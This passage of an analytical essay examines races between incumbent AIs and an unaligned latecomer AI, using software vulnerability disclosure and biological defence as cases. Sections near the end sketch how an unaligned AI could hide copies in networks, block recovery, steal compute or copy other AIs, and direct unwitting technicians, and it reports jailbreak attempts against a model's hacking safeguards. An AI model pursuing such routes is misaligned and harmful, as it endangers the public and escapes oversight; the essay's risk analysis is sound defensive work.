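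MIRI's method has its own weaknesses. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the high figures came from two unusually inefficient models, which made almost any later model look efficient. The author left them out and still got 44-fold by one average and 16-fold by the other. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable, because its results ranged from almost no improvement at some capability levels to a factor of many thousands at others. The commenter also noted that newer models may have been tuned to do well on tests, and that many of them use more computing power when they run. Even so, the author and the commenter made similar predictions for one recent model's capability level, with one expecting a 13-fold fall over the next year and the other a 20-fold fall.

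*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several lower estimates, including one that the computing power needed for the main stage of training fell about 2.7-fold each year from 2012 to 2023, halving every 8.4 months. That estimate leaves out later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has occurred. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data. If so, incumbents might be able to slow a latecomer by keeping their best data private.

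These rates translate into the following waits for someone with a hundredth of the computing power:

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time until a hundredth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The calculation assumes that the latecomer's makers learn of every improvement at once and never buy more computers. Even the shortest wait in the table is much longer than the four-month lag of open-weight models, because some companies that publish their models have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' resources. The lead over the latecomer lasts until somebody publishes a suitable AI, steals one or can afford to train one, whichever happens first. At present, publication seems likely to come well before training becomes affordable. If governments stopped the publication of dangerous models, training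 costs would matter much more.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows what malicious people will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. Her examples include helping the operators of power and water systems improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large attack. Many such measures don't involve AI.

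Toner argues that governments should not try to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She compares AI to an imaginary nuclear technology that needs less and less uranium for each bomb. At first, governments could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks indefinite control of AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

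She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping the newest models private. The other is to predict abilities earlier, so that work on defences can begin sooner. In the race model, starting work on a defence two years before anyone has found the specific option has the same effect as two more years of lead. It would reduce the risk in the slow-defence case from 92.5 to about 45 per cent. Such an early start is possible only for general defences, such as protective equipment that works against many diseases, because nobody can start repairing a particular software flaw before finding it.

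A buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner notes that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Everyone would then gain the ability almost as soon as its discoverers did. Incumbents could not prevent this by keeping their newest AIs private, because people would already have the older models on their computers.

Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AIs that are more capable than humans, because people have no experience with such a problem. A latecomer facing strong incumbents is an intermediate case. It may be more capable than any person, but aligned AIs at least as capable would be helping to prepare the defences. That removes only part of her worry, because people would still have to approve, pay for and install most of what the AIs proposed, and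 she thinks the buffer might be too short even against human attackers.

### What happens when both sides search harder

AI is likely to increase search rates on both sides, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that such effects often don't cancel out. Using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, they concluded that growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

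According to an article in War on the Rocks, greater effort at first mainly helps the attacker find software flaws that the defender has missed. In the long run, the defender finds and repairs every flaw, which leaves the attacker nothing to use.

As both sides find more flaws, the attacker's advantage can grow at first and then shrink. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds the same fraction of them, independently and at random. If each finds 10 per cent, the attacker knows of, on average, 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 flaws that the defender doesn't. That average peaks at 25 when each side finds half the flaws, then falls back to 9 at 90 per cent and to zero at 100 per cent.

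A latecomer with fewer resources would find fewer flaws, but the pattern would be the same. If it always finds a tenth as many as the incumbents, it has 0.9 usable flaws on average when they find 10 per cent, 2.5 when they find half and 0.1 when they find 99 per cent. The danger nearly triples before it falls, even though the incumbents are always well ahead. If a single flaw could lead to a catastrophe, the incumbents need to get through the middle stage quickly, preferably before a latecomer exists.

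The encouraging part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if the number of weaknesses is limited and the defender can repair each one soon after finding it. Programmers add flaws whenever they write new code, so defenders may never find them all, but they could still keep the number very low. Where most weaknesses had no repair, the incumbents could find all of them and remain exposed. More investment would then help the latecomer find weaknesses to exploit but bring the incumbents little benefit.

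The race model similarly implies that faster research reduces risk only where people can act on discoveries fast enough. Suppose AI makes both sides search ten times as fast, so that d = 100 and a = 10, while closing times stay the same. The risk then falls from 0.2 per cent to practically zero if defences are quick, but rises from 92.5 per cent to practically 100 if they take three years.

### When the defenders' research helps the attacker

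The discussion so far has assumed that the incumbents' discoveries help only the incumbents. But when they find a dangerous option, they have to write it down, tell the people who will build the defence, and often distribute the defence to the public. Any of these steps could reveal the option to the latecomer.

A software fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox web browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had found the flaws first, but their fixes made attacks easier until users received them.

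In the race model, the effect of a leak depends on how long the option stays open afterwards. If the latecomer always learns of the incumbents' discoveries immediately, the risk in the quick-defence case rises only from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, because the incumbents have usually finished their defence before the latecomer exists. In the slow-defence case, it rises from 92.5 to 100 per cent.

Leaks do the most harm when the latecomer would probably not have found the option by itself. Suppose finding it alone would take the latecomer 100 years on average. If the incumbents never look for the option, the latecomer has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it within its first ten years. If they do look, and a defence takes three years, the latecomer's chance of finding it before the defence is ready is about 2.6 per cent. But a 10 per cent chance of a leak raises this to about 12 per cent. Over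 ten years, searching would be worthwhile only if the chance of a leak was below about 7 per cent. Over a longer period the case for searching gets stronger, because incumbents who search eventually have a defence, while an option they never look for stays open.

The incumbents could also create a new danger themselves. To test a defence, researchers may want a working example of the attack, which somebody could steal or release by accident. Even harmless research can make the latecomer's search easier by supplying better instruments, data or theories. The latecomer's search rate therefore depends partly on how much progress the incumbents make.

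Incumbents can reduce these risks by limiting who sees a discovery, sending out repairs quickly and studying general defences that don't require a working weapon. But secrecy can make an option take longer to close, because the organisations that have to install a defence may ignore unexplained instructions. An option with no possible defence is harder still. By finding it, the incumbents could learn which materials or activities to control, but they would have to keep the restrictions from revealing what they had found. Szilard's government failed to do this in the "easy nukes" story.

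## What does software security show about finding and fixing weaknesses first?

Software is the best available test of the race, because AIs working for defenders and for attackers already search much of the same code. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the program's makers don't know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it.

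A well-meaning person who finds a flaw tells the program's makers privately, which is called disclosure. The makers then write a corrected version, called a patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention that finders publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner.

Software is therefore safe from a flaw only after people have found the flaw, written a fix and installed it. The last two steps make up the closing time, which finding flaws faster doesn't shorten.

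### Giving defenders the model first

In February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Two months later, the company had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

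Project Glasswing is an attempt to create lead time. It began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more. Aydogan (2026), in *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*, reports that the new partners came from more than 15 countries and worked in fields such as power, water and health care. In August, SecurityWeek reported that customers can also have a later model, Mythos 5, scan their code, and that they receive a list of flaws but not access to the model.

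OpenAI has taken a different approach with Astra, which *Path to Astra* (2026) rates as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to give its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and then to members of Daybreak Blue, part of the company's programme for defenders.

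Anthropic at first withheld a whole model, whereas OpenAI relies on safeguards to block one ability of a model that many people can use. These safeguards have improved but still sometimes fail. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of monitoring to catch some of the attempts that get through.

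Safeguards also hinder defenders, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to do so more than it would like at launch. A security architect quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* said that responders to the July break-in at Hugging Face could not use frontier models during the incident. Incumbents who restrict access to a dangerous ability have to decide in advance who may use it in an emergency.

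### Many discoveries and few repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

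Open-source projects had more trouble because many depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in such projects. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) recorded the count as of May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
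| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports and produced about 23 patches a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reported flaws that remained, even if Anthropic sent no more. Most of the 37,966 possible flaws had not reached them, since somebody usually has to check that a flaw is real first. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of those.

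Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the May figure may include duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals.

The backlog may be less alarming than it looks. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches. The totals also include minor flaws that a busy volunteer can sensibly leave for later. By May, the firms had confirmed that 91 per cent of the apparently serious flaws they checked were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as Mythos Preview had estimated.

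However, maintainers were slow with serious flaws too. In May, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then had a patch. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but an average taken that early can include few of the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Organisations can fix flaws much faster in code they own. Companies using a weaker Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies fixing their own programs instead of going through volunteers. How quickly flaws are fixed therefore depends heavily on who is responsible for the software and whether anyone pays them to maintain it. In August, Anthropic responded to this problem by offering $35 million in credits for open-source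 security.

### What outsiders make of the figures

The security expert Bruce Schneier is sceptical of the project. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complains that almost none of the flaws have been fixed and that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Outside tests by AISI cast some doubt on this, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. But those attacks involve much more than finding flaws, so the tests don't settle the matter.

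In the most detailed independent check, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the entries published in 2026. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 in its headline count. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 of those 25 weren't vulnerabilities.

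The curl result seems to conflict with the 94 per cent that the outside firms confirmed. This may be partly because Anthropic also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. The firms also count a flaw as real even if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, for example because it affects code that hardly ever runs. Curl is only one project, so its rejection rate may not be typical, but it shows that an AI can add to the defenders' work without making anyone safer.

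Garrity knew of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws, and he takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had found the flaws first. Some attacks also go unnoticed, so the true number could be higher.

None of these figures measure how widely patches are installed, and Anthropic warns that a patch may exist without being widely installed. A browser can update itself within days, but the operator of a power station may have to test a patch and wait for a planned shutdown. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, as researchers showed with Firefox. The security researcher Himanshu Anand claims in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) that AI can now produce a working exploit from a patch in 30 minutes. If he is right,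 slow installation is more dangerous than it used to be.

### How long the defenders have

AISI measures AIs' hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete unaided. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, AISI reported that this length was doubling about every eight months. Progress has probably been faster since then, because AISI later described Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as two of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

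One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and the best result in May was 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. The simulated network has no staff or software defending it, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-guarded company.

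In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long such abilities take to spread by comparing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the simulated attacks, it did about as well as one released nearly seven months before it. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

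Open-weight models are also cheap, which matters to a latecomer with few resources. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Safeguards in the open-weight models hardly interfered with the tests.

AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the jumps of April 2026 as quickly. A later test gives this some support. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. In June, Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months, which is longer than AISI's measured lag.

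Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day they get a new model, and an open-weight model can find the same flaw four to seven months later. If the maintainers produce a patch after 90 days, users have one to four months to install it. If the patch takes six months, users have at most a month, and attackers may already be looking for the flaw. Most of the open-source flaws reported by May had waited more than five months, so a lead of four to seven months is too short for many of them, though it is probably long enough for a browser that updates itself.

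This calculation favors the defenders because it assumes they find every flaw on the first day, which they don't. It also assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight model instead of stealing a closed one or getting past its safeguards.

### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

Defenders can't patch flaws that only an attacker has found. Two studies from 2017, before AI was much help in finding flaws, tried to measure how often separate searchers find the same ones. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders disclosed 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws each year. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software such as browsers and estimated that two or more people had independently found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year.

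The difference is probably due in part to the kinds of flaws studied. Skilled people had chosen to keep the flaws in the RAND collection secret and turn them into exploits, so those flaws may have been unusually hard to find.

Suppose an attacker holds 100 secret flaws, and defenders patch each one as soon as they find it. If they find 5.7 per cent of the remaining flaws each year, the attacker still has about 75 after five years. If they find 20 per cent a year, about 33 are left, and if they find 80 per cent, probably none are.

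AI may be increasing the overlap, but the evidence so far is weak. Anand mentions a single case, in which ten unrelated researchers found the same bug within six weeks. Garrity notes that entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, and he concludes that other people had found the flaws while they were waiting to be fixed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase isn't direct evidence that outsiders found the same flaws.

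More than a fifth of the entries in the ledger were repeats, which would be consistent with similar AIs continuing to find the same flaws. The repeats could also have another cause, such as one mistake that makes a program crash in several ways and gets reported several times. A better test would be to give the same code to AIs from different companies and compare the flaws they find.

More overlap would help defenders who patch quickly and hurt those who don't. When hardly anyone else could find a flaw, a maintainer could leave it for a year at little risk. If every capable AI can find it within weeks, leaving it unrepaired invites attack. The case for a disclosure period shorter than the conventional 90 days is stronger than it was, but Anand goes too far in concluding that the convention no longer protects anyone, because the makers still need time to write a patch.

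### Could defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result, in which heavy investment eventually favours the defender, depends on defenders being able to find nearly all the flaws. The overlap between two searches gives a way to estimate how many there are. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the total is roughly:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if two searches each find 100 flaws and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 500, and the searches have together found only 180. If 80 are the same, the estimated total is 125, and they have found 120. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find. Two similar AIs would find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the estimate would be too low.

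So far, better models have kept finding more flaws. The jump between the two Firefox versions suggests that Opus 4.6 had missed many. In September, five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. The growth in Anthropic's totals is weaker evidence, because the company has been scanning more projects as well as using stronger models.

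Even so, any particular version of a program has a finite number of serious flaws. Since programmers keep adding new ones, defenders would do better to check new code before anyone uses it. If a company adds 100 flaws a year and its AI catches 99 per cent of them before release, one new flaw a year reaches users. Defenders can then work through the old flaws without falling further behind.

Formal verification, the method behind the seL4 microkernel, could make it irrelevant whether attackers or defenders search for weaknesses faster. An easier measure is to write programs in languages that prevent common errors. About two-thirds of the catalogue entries on Anthropic's dashboard in November were memory errors, in which a program uses a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these, although one entry was in a file written in Rust.

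AIs could make verification much less work by writing the proofs. A small, well-tested program can check a proof automatically, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote it. This would remove some of the human review that now delays repairs. According to TNW (2026), Anthropic's $35 million fund can give grants for designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

A proof is only as good as the description of what the program should do. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A safer programming language might not have prevented this logic error. A proof could have, but only if someone had correctly specified which certificates to accept. Proofs also don't stop an employee from giving away a password. Once in place, verification works against flaws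 that nobody has found, but it is slow to put in place because replacing old software in factories and power stations could take decades.

### From a severe attack to devastation

A cyberattack could be extremely harmful and still fall well short of Bostrom's threshold. If an attack halved world output for three months and everything then recovered, the world would lose an eighth of a year's output. The smallest fall that meets Bostrom's definition, 50 per cent for a decade, would be a loss of five years' output, or 40 times as much. Deaths are also unlikely to reach 15 per cent of humanity. Anthropic said that an attack on the code of most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people, but even 100 million deaths would be only a twelfth of the number in Bostrom's definition.

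Software damage is usually easier to undo than physical damage. Owners can disconnect computers, erase them and reinstall clean copies of the software, and the buildings, machines and skilled workers are still there. An attack that works on one kind of computer may fail on another. People can run some equipment by hand for a while, though modern power grids and supply chains would be hard to run this way for long.

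A cyberattack could cause devastation by itself only if several of these sources of resilience failed together. It would have to stop electricity, water and food distribution in many countries at once, for long enough that people starved or died of disease. This is more likely if essential systems everywhere rely on the same few pieces of software. The attack would also have to prevent recovery, either by damaging equipment that takes years to replace or by returning whenever people restored their systems.

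An AI latecomer might be better at preventing recovery than human attackers have been. If it had hidden copies of itself in many networks, it could keep attacking as people tried to rebuild, and perhaps nobody would know which computers were safe. But unless it had its own machines, it would be destroying the ones it ran on. The incumbents would also be using their AIs to repair the damage, if the attack hadn't disabled or taken over them too.

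Hacking may therefore be more dangerous as a step towards something else. A latecomer could use it to steal money, take over computing power or copy one of the incumbents' AIs, and so start to catch up. It might also use stolen information or hijacked equipment to build or release a weapon that software patches can't stop.

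## What do biological threats show about dangers that are slow to close?

When a software company fixes a flaw, it can copy the fix to a billion computers at almost no cost. In biology, the attack has this advantage, because a pathogen (a virus or organism that causes disease) multiplies in each person it infects, while somebody has to manufacture and deliver every vaccine dose, mask and air filter. This is the main reason discussions of easy catastrophes so often focus on biology. A disease would also leave an unaligned AI's computers unharmed, though the AI might still need the people who fell ill.

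### An attack that makes its own copies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that biology strongly favours the attacker. They note that many viruses still have no cure. New cures and vaccines take a long time to develop, and an engineered pathogen could do most of its damage before they were ready. Unlike other weapons of mass destruction, pathogens reproduce, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster.

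Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease and infections double every three days. If nothing slows the spread, infections reach a billion after about 23 doublings, or 70 days. If infections double every week, it takes about 163 days. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or avoid one another, but a defence that takes a year to prepare would still come too late for many people.

A disease must be highly lethal as well as fast-spreading to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation by killing 15 per cent of humanity. If it infected half of all people, it would have to kill 30 per cent of those infected. Covid-19 killed something like 20 million people, about a sixtieth of the number required. The Black Death came much closer. Hendrycks and colleagues put its toll at around half of Europe's population, and Europe then held perhaps a fifth of humanity, so deaths there alone may have been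 a tenth of humanity. But medieval Europeans didn't know what caused the disease and had no effective treatment, so the same pathogen would do far less harm today.

### Defences that work against an unknown disease

The argument that attackers have the advantage is strongest for vaccines and drugs, because most of them work only against particular diseases. A well-fitting respirator (a mask that filters the air) blocks airborne particles whatever they contain, so people can use it before anyone has identified the pathogen. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think that such general measures could probably reduce biological risk whether or not AI is involved. Their examples include reducing transmission indoors, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and making laboratories safer.

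Barriers also don't have to be perfect to stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. If masks prevent half of these infections and cleaner air prevents 40 per cent of the rest, each person infects only 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others. An outbreak of 100 cases then dies out after about 1,000 cases in total. With only one of the two measures, it would keep growing. Partial defences can work against an epidemic because it has to keep getting past them, whereas a software attacker may need to get past one only once.

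The same two measures would fail against a disease that spread twice as easily, because each infected person would still pass it to 1.8 others. They would do little against a disease that spread through food, water or insects. Some people will also refuse or be unable to wear the masks.

Defenders can gain time by noticing an outbreak early. If cases double every three days, finding the outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of 100,000 gives them an extra 20 days. Early detection is harder if people spread the disease before they have symptoms. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological security, treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring systems failed.

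An attacker has to make the pathogen before it can copy itself. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see serious obstacles for beginners, who would have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complicated procedures. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed at this stage.

A biological attacker therefore has the greatest advantage once a dangerous disease is spreading widely, and a much smaller one before then. But defenders have their best opportunities early, when they may not know that anyone is planning an attack.

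### Screening orders for DNA

One such opportunity arises when somebody orders DNA. Many companies make DNA to order for researchers, and most of the large ones compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. Bengio and colleagues explain that synthetic DNA is probably the simplest way to make a modified pathogen, so screening could block the attempt or at least force the attacker to use a harder method.

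AI has already exposed a weakness in this defence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI programs for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software often failed to recognize. They never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

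The researchers reported the problem privately to the makers of the screening software, much as someone would report a software flaw, and helped them to fix it. This took about ten months. The repaired software detected on average about 97 per cent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to be harmful. The researchers published only after the repair, and gave the most sensitive data to an organisation that controls access to it.

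In this case, the defenders found the danger first and closed most of it before describing it publicly. The incumbents would hope to do the same with each option they found. But the repair was to software, the quickest part of biological defence to change. The repair also protects people only if the companies that make DNA install it, and screening is still voluntary in much of the world.

Someone who kept trying could still succeed despite a 97 per cent detection rate, but companies could make repeated attempts riskier by reporting suspicious orders to one another and to the police. A blocked order would then provide early evidence that someone was planning an attack, which a blocked computer virus seldom does.

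### How long would each defence take?

Covid-19 is the best evidence of how long it takes to put biological defences in place. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. About half of the world's population had received at least one dose by November 2021.

Designing the vaccine took almost none of this time. Moderna settled on its design within days of the genome's publication and spent most of the year on trials and manufacturing. An AI that could design a vaccine in a minute would have saved only days. AIs might shorten trials by predicting which vaccines would fail, and robots might build factories faster, but volunteers' immune systems would still need weeks to respond.

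General defences such as masks are valuable partly because they give people time to make specific ones such as vaccines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In the earlier example, infections reached a billion in 70 days. If masks and other precautions halved the growth rate, reaching a billion would take 140 days, and the first doses could arrive in time to help.

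Protective equipment is simple to design but can run out when everyone wants it at once. American hospitals had to reuse disposable respirators in 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration didn't recommend an end to this until April 2021. A stockpile would avoid most of the delay. Reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers would cost a country $300 million, at an assumed price of $30 each. If the country stored them near those workers, it could hand them out within days.

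Cleaner indoor air would probably take longest. ASHRAE, the American society that sets standards for ventilation, published its first standard for controlling infectious particles in July 2023, more than three years into the COVID-19 pandemic. Owners still have to install the equipment. If ventilation systems last 20 years and owners improve them only when they wear out, half of buildings will have better air after ten years. Portable filters would be much faster if there were enough of them.

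| Defence | Rough closing time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing DNA-order screening | 10 months, plus installation | The repair described in 2025 |
| A new vaccine, first authorized use | 11 months; the goal is about 3 | Covid-19 and the 100-day goal |
| A first dose for half the world | 22 months | Covid-19 |
| Enough respirators for hospitals | About 14 months, or days from a stockpile | American shortages in 2020 and 2021 |
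| Better air in half of buildings | About 10 years | Replacement when equipment wears out |

These estimates come from one pandemic and one software repair, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A deadlier disease might make governments act faster, or it might keep workers away from the factories that make the equipment.

Hacking abilities have reached open-weight models within four to seven months. If biological abilities spread as quickly, incumbents who began work on any of these defences only after finding a danger would usually be too late. But they can start on respirators and air filters now, so stockpiling masks ten years before an AI discovers a new biological danger might be worth more than the discovery itself.

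### What AI adds so far

AIs do very well on written tests of biological knowledge. In a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. But a person may still be unable to turn good advice into successful laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without the filters that usually block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had to choose their own materials and work out the procedures.

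Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of its users succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

After the trial, the researchers combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

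The trial is reassuring about what beginners could do with the AIs of mid-2025, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because AIs, specialized tools and people's skill at using them are improving.

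The trial may have made the task easier by giving participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to acquire without attracting attention. AI might help an attacker plan how to do this. Bengio and colleagues describe another study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, though many had few participants or used models that soon became outdated.

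### When the AI is in charge

In the trial, the AI's knowledge was useful only if a beginner asked the right question, understood the answer and had steady hands. An unaligned AI would not have to rely on beginners. It could hire experienced technicians, who would be better at all three. It could also divide the work among people who didn't know its purpose, or direct automated equipment, which would need only correct instructions.

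AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment and biological design programs. Bengio and colleagues report that these agents can speed up research by repeatedly designing and testing proteins. They also describe an AI that designed a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria and not people. Only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI programs in one survey had any safeguards.

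However, many AI-generated designs don't work until somebody has tested and corrected them, which takes time and materials. Running more copies of an AI can get papers read faster, but it can't make cells grow faster. Hired workers might become suspicious, and a company that rents out laboratory equipment can keep records and refuse customers. The latecomer might have all the expertise it needed and still spend months trying to buy supplies without anyone finding out.

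The trial therefore can't give a useful estimate of the risk from such an AI. A better test would measure how much laboratory work an AI could complete on its own, using harmless organisms and ordinary contractors, and how often the contractors noticed something wrong. It would also show which checks worked.

AI companies have had to set safeguards before such evidence exists. Each leading company defines levels of biological ability at which its models need stronger protection. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that neither company had definite evidence that its models had crossed the threshold. Each acted because it could not rule out that its models would give beginners meaningful help. This caution is sensible when a danger takes years to close, but it means that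 a model can have the strictest safeguards without being proven dangerous.

Someone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. So company thresholds can delay the spread of an ability, but they cannot replace masks, screening and other defences that work whichever AI an attacker uses.

### Mirror bacteria and the decision not to build

Some biological dangers may have no adequate defence once the pathogen exists. The clearest candidate is mirror bacteria, which Nielsen suggests as a possible recipe for ruin. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

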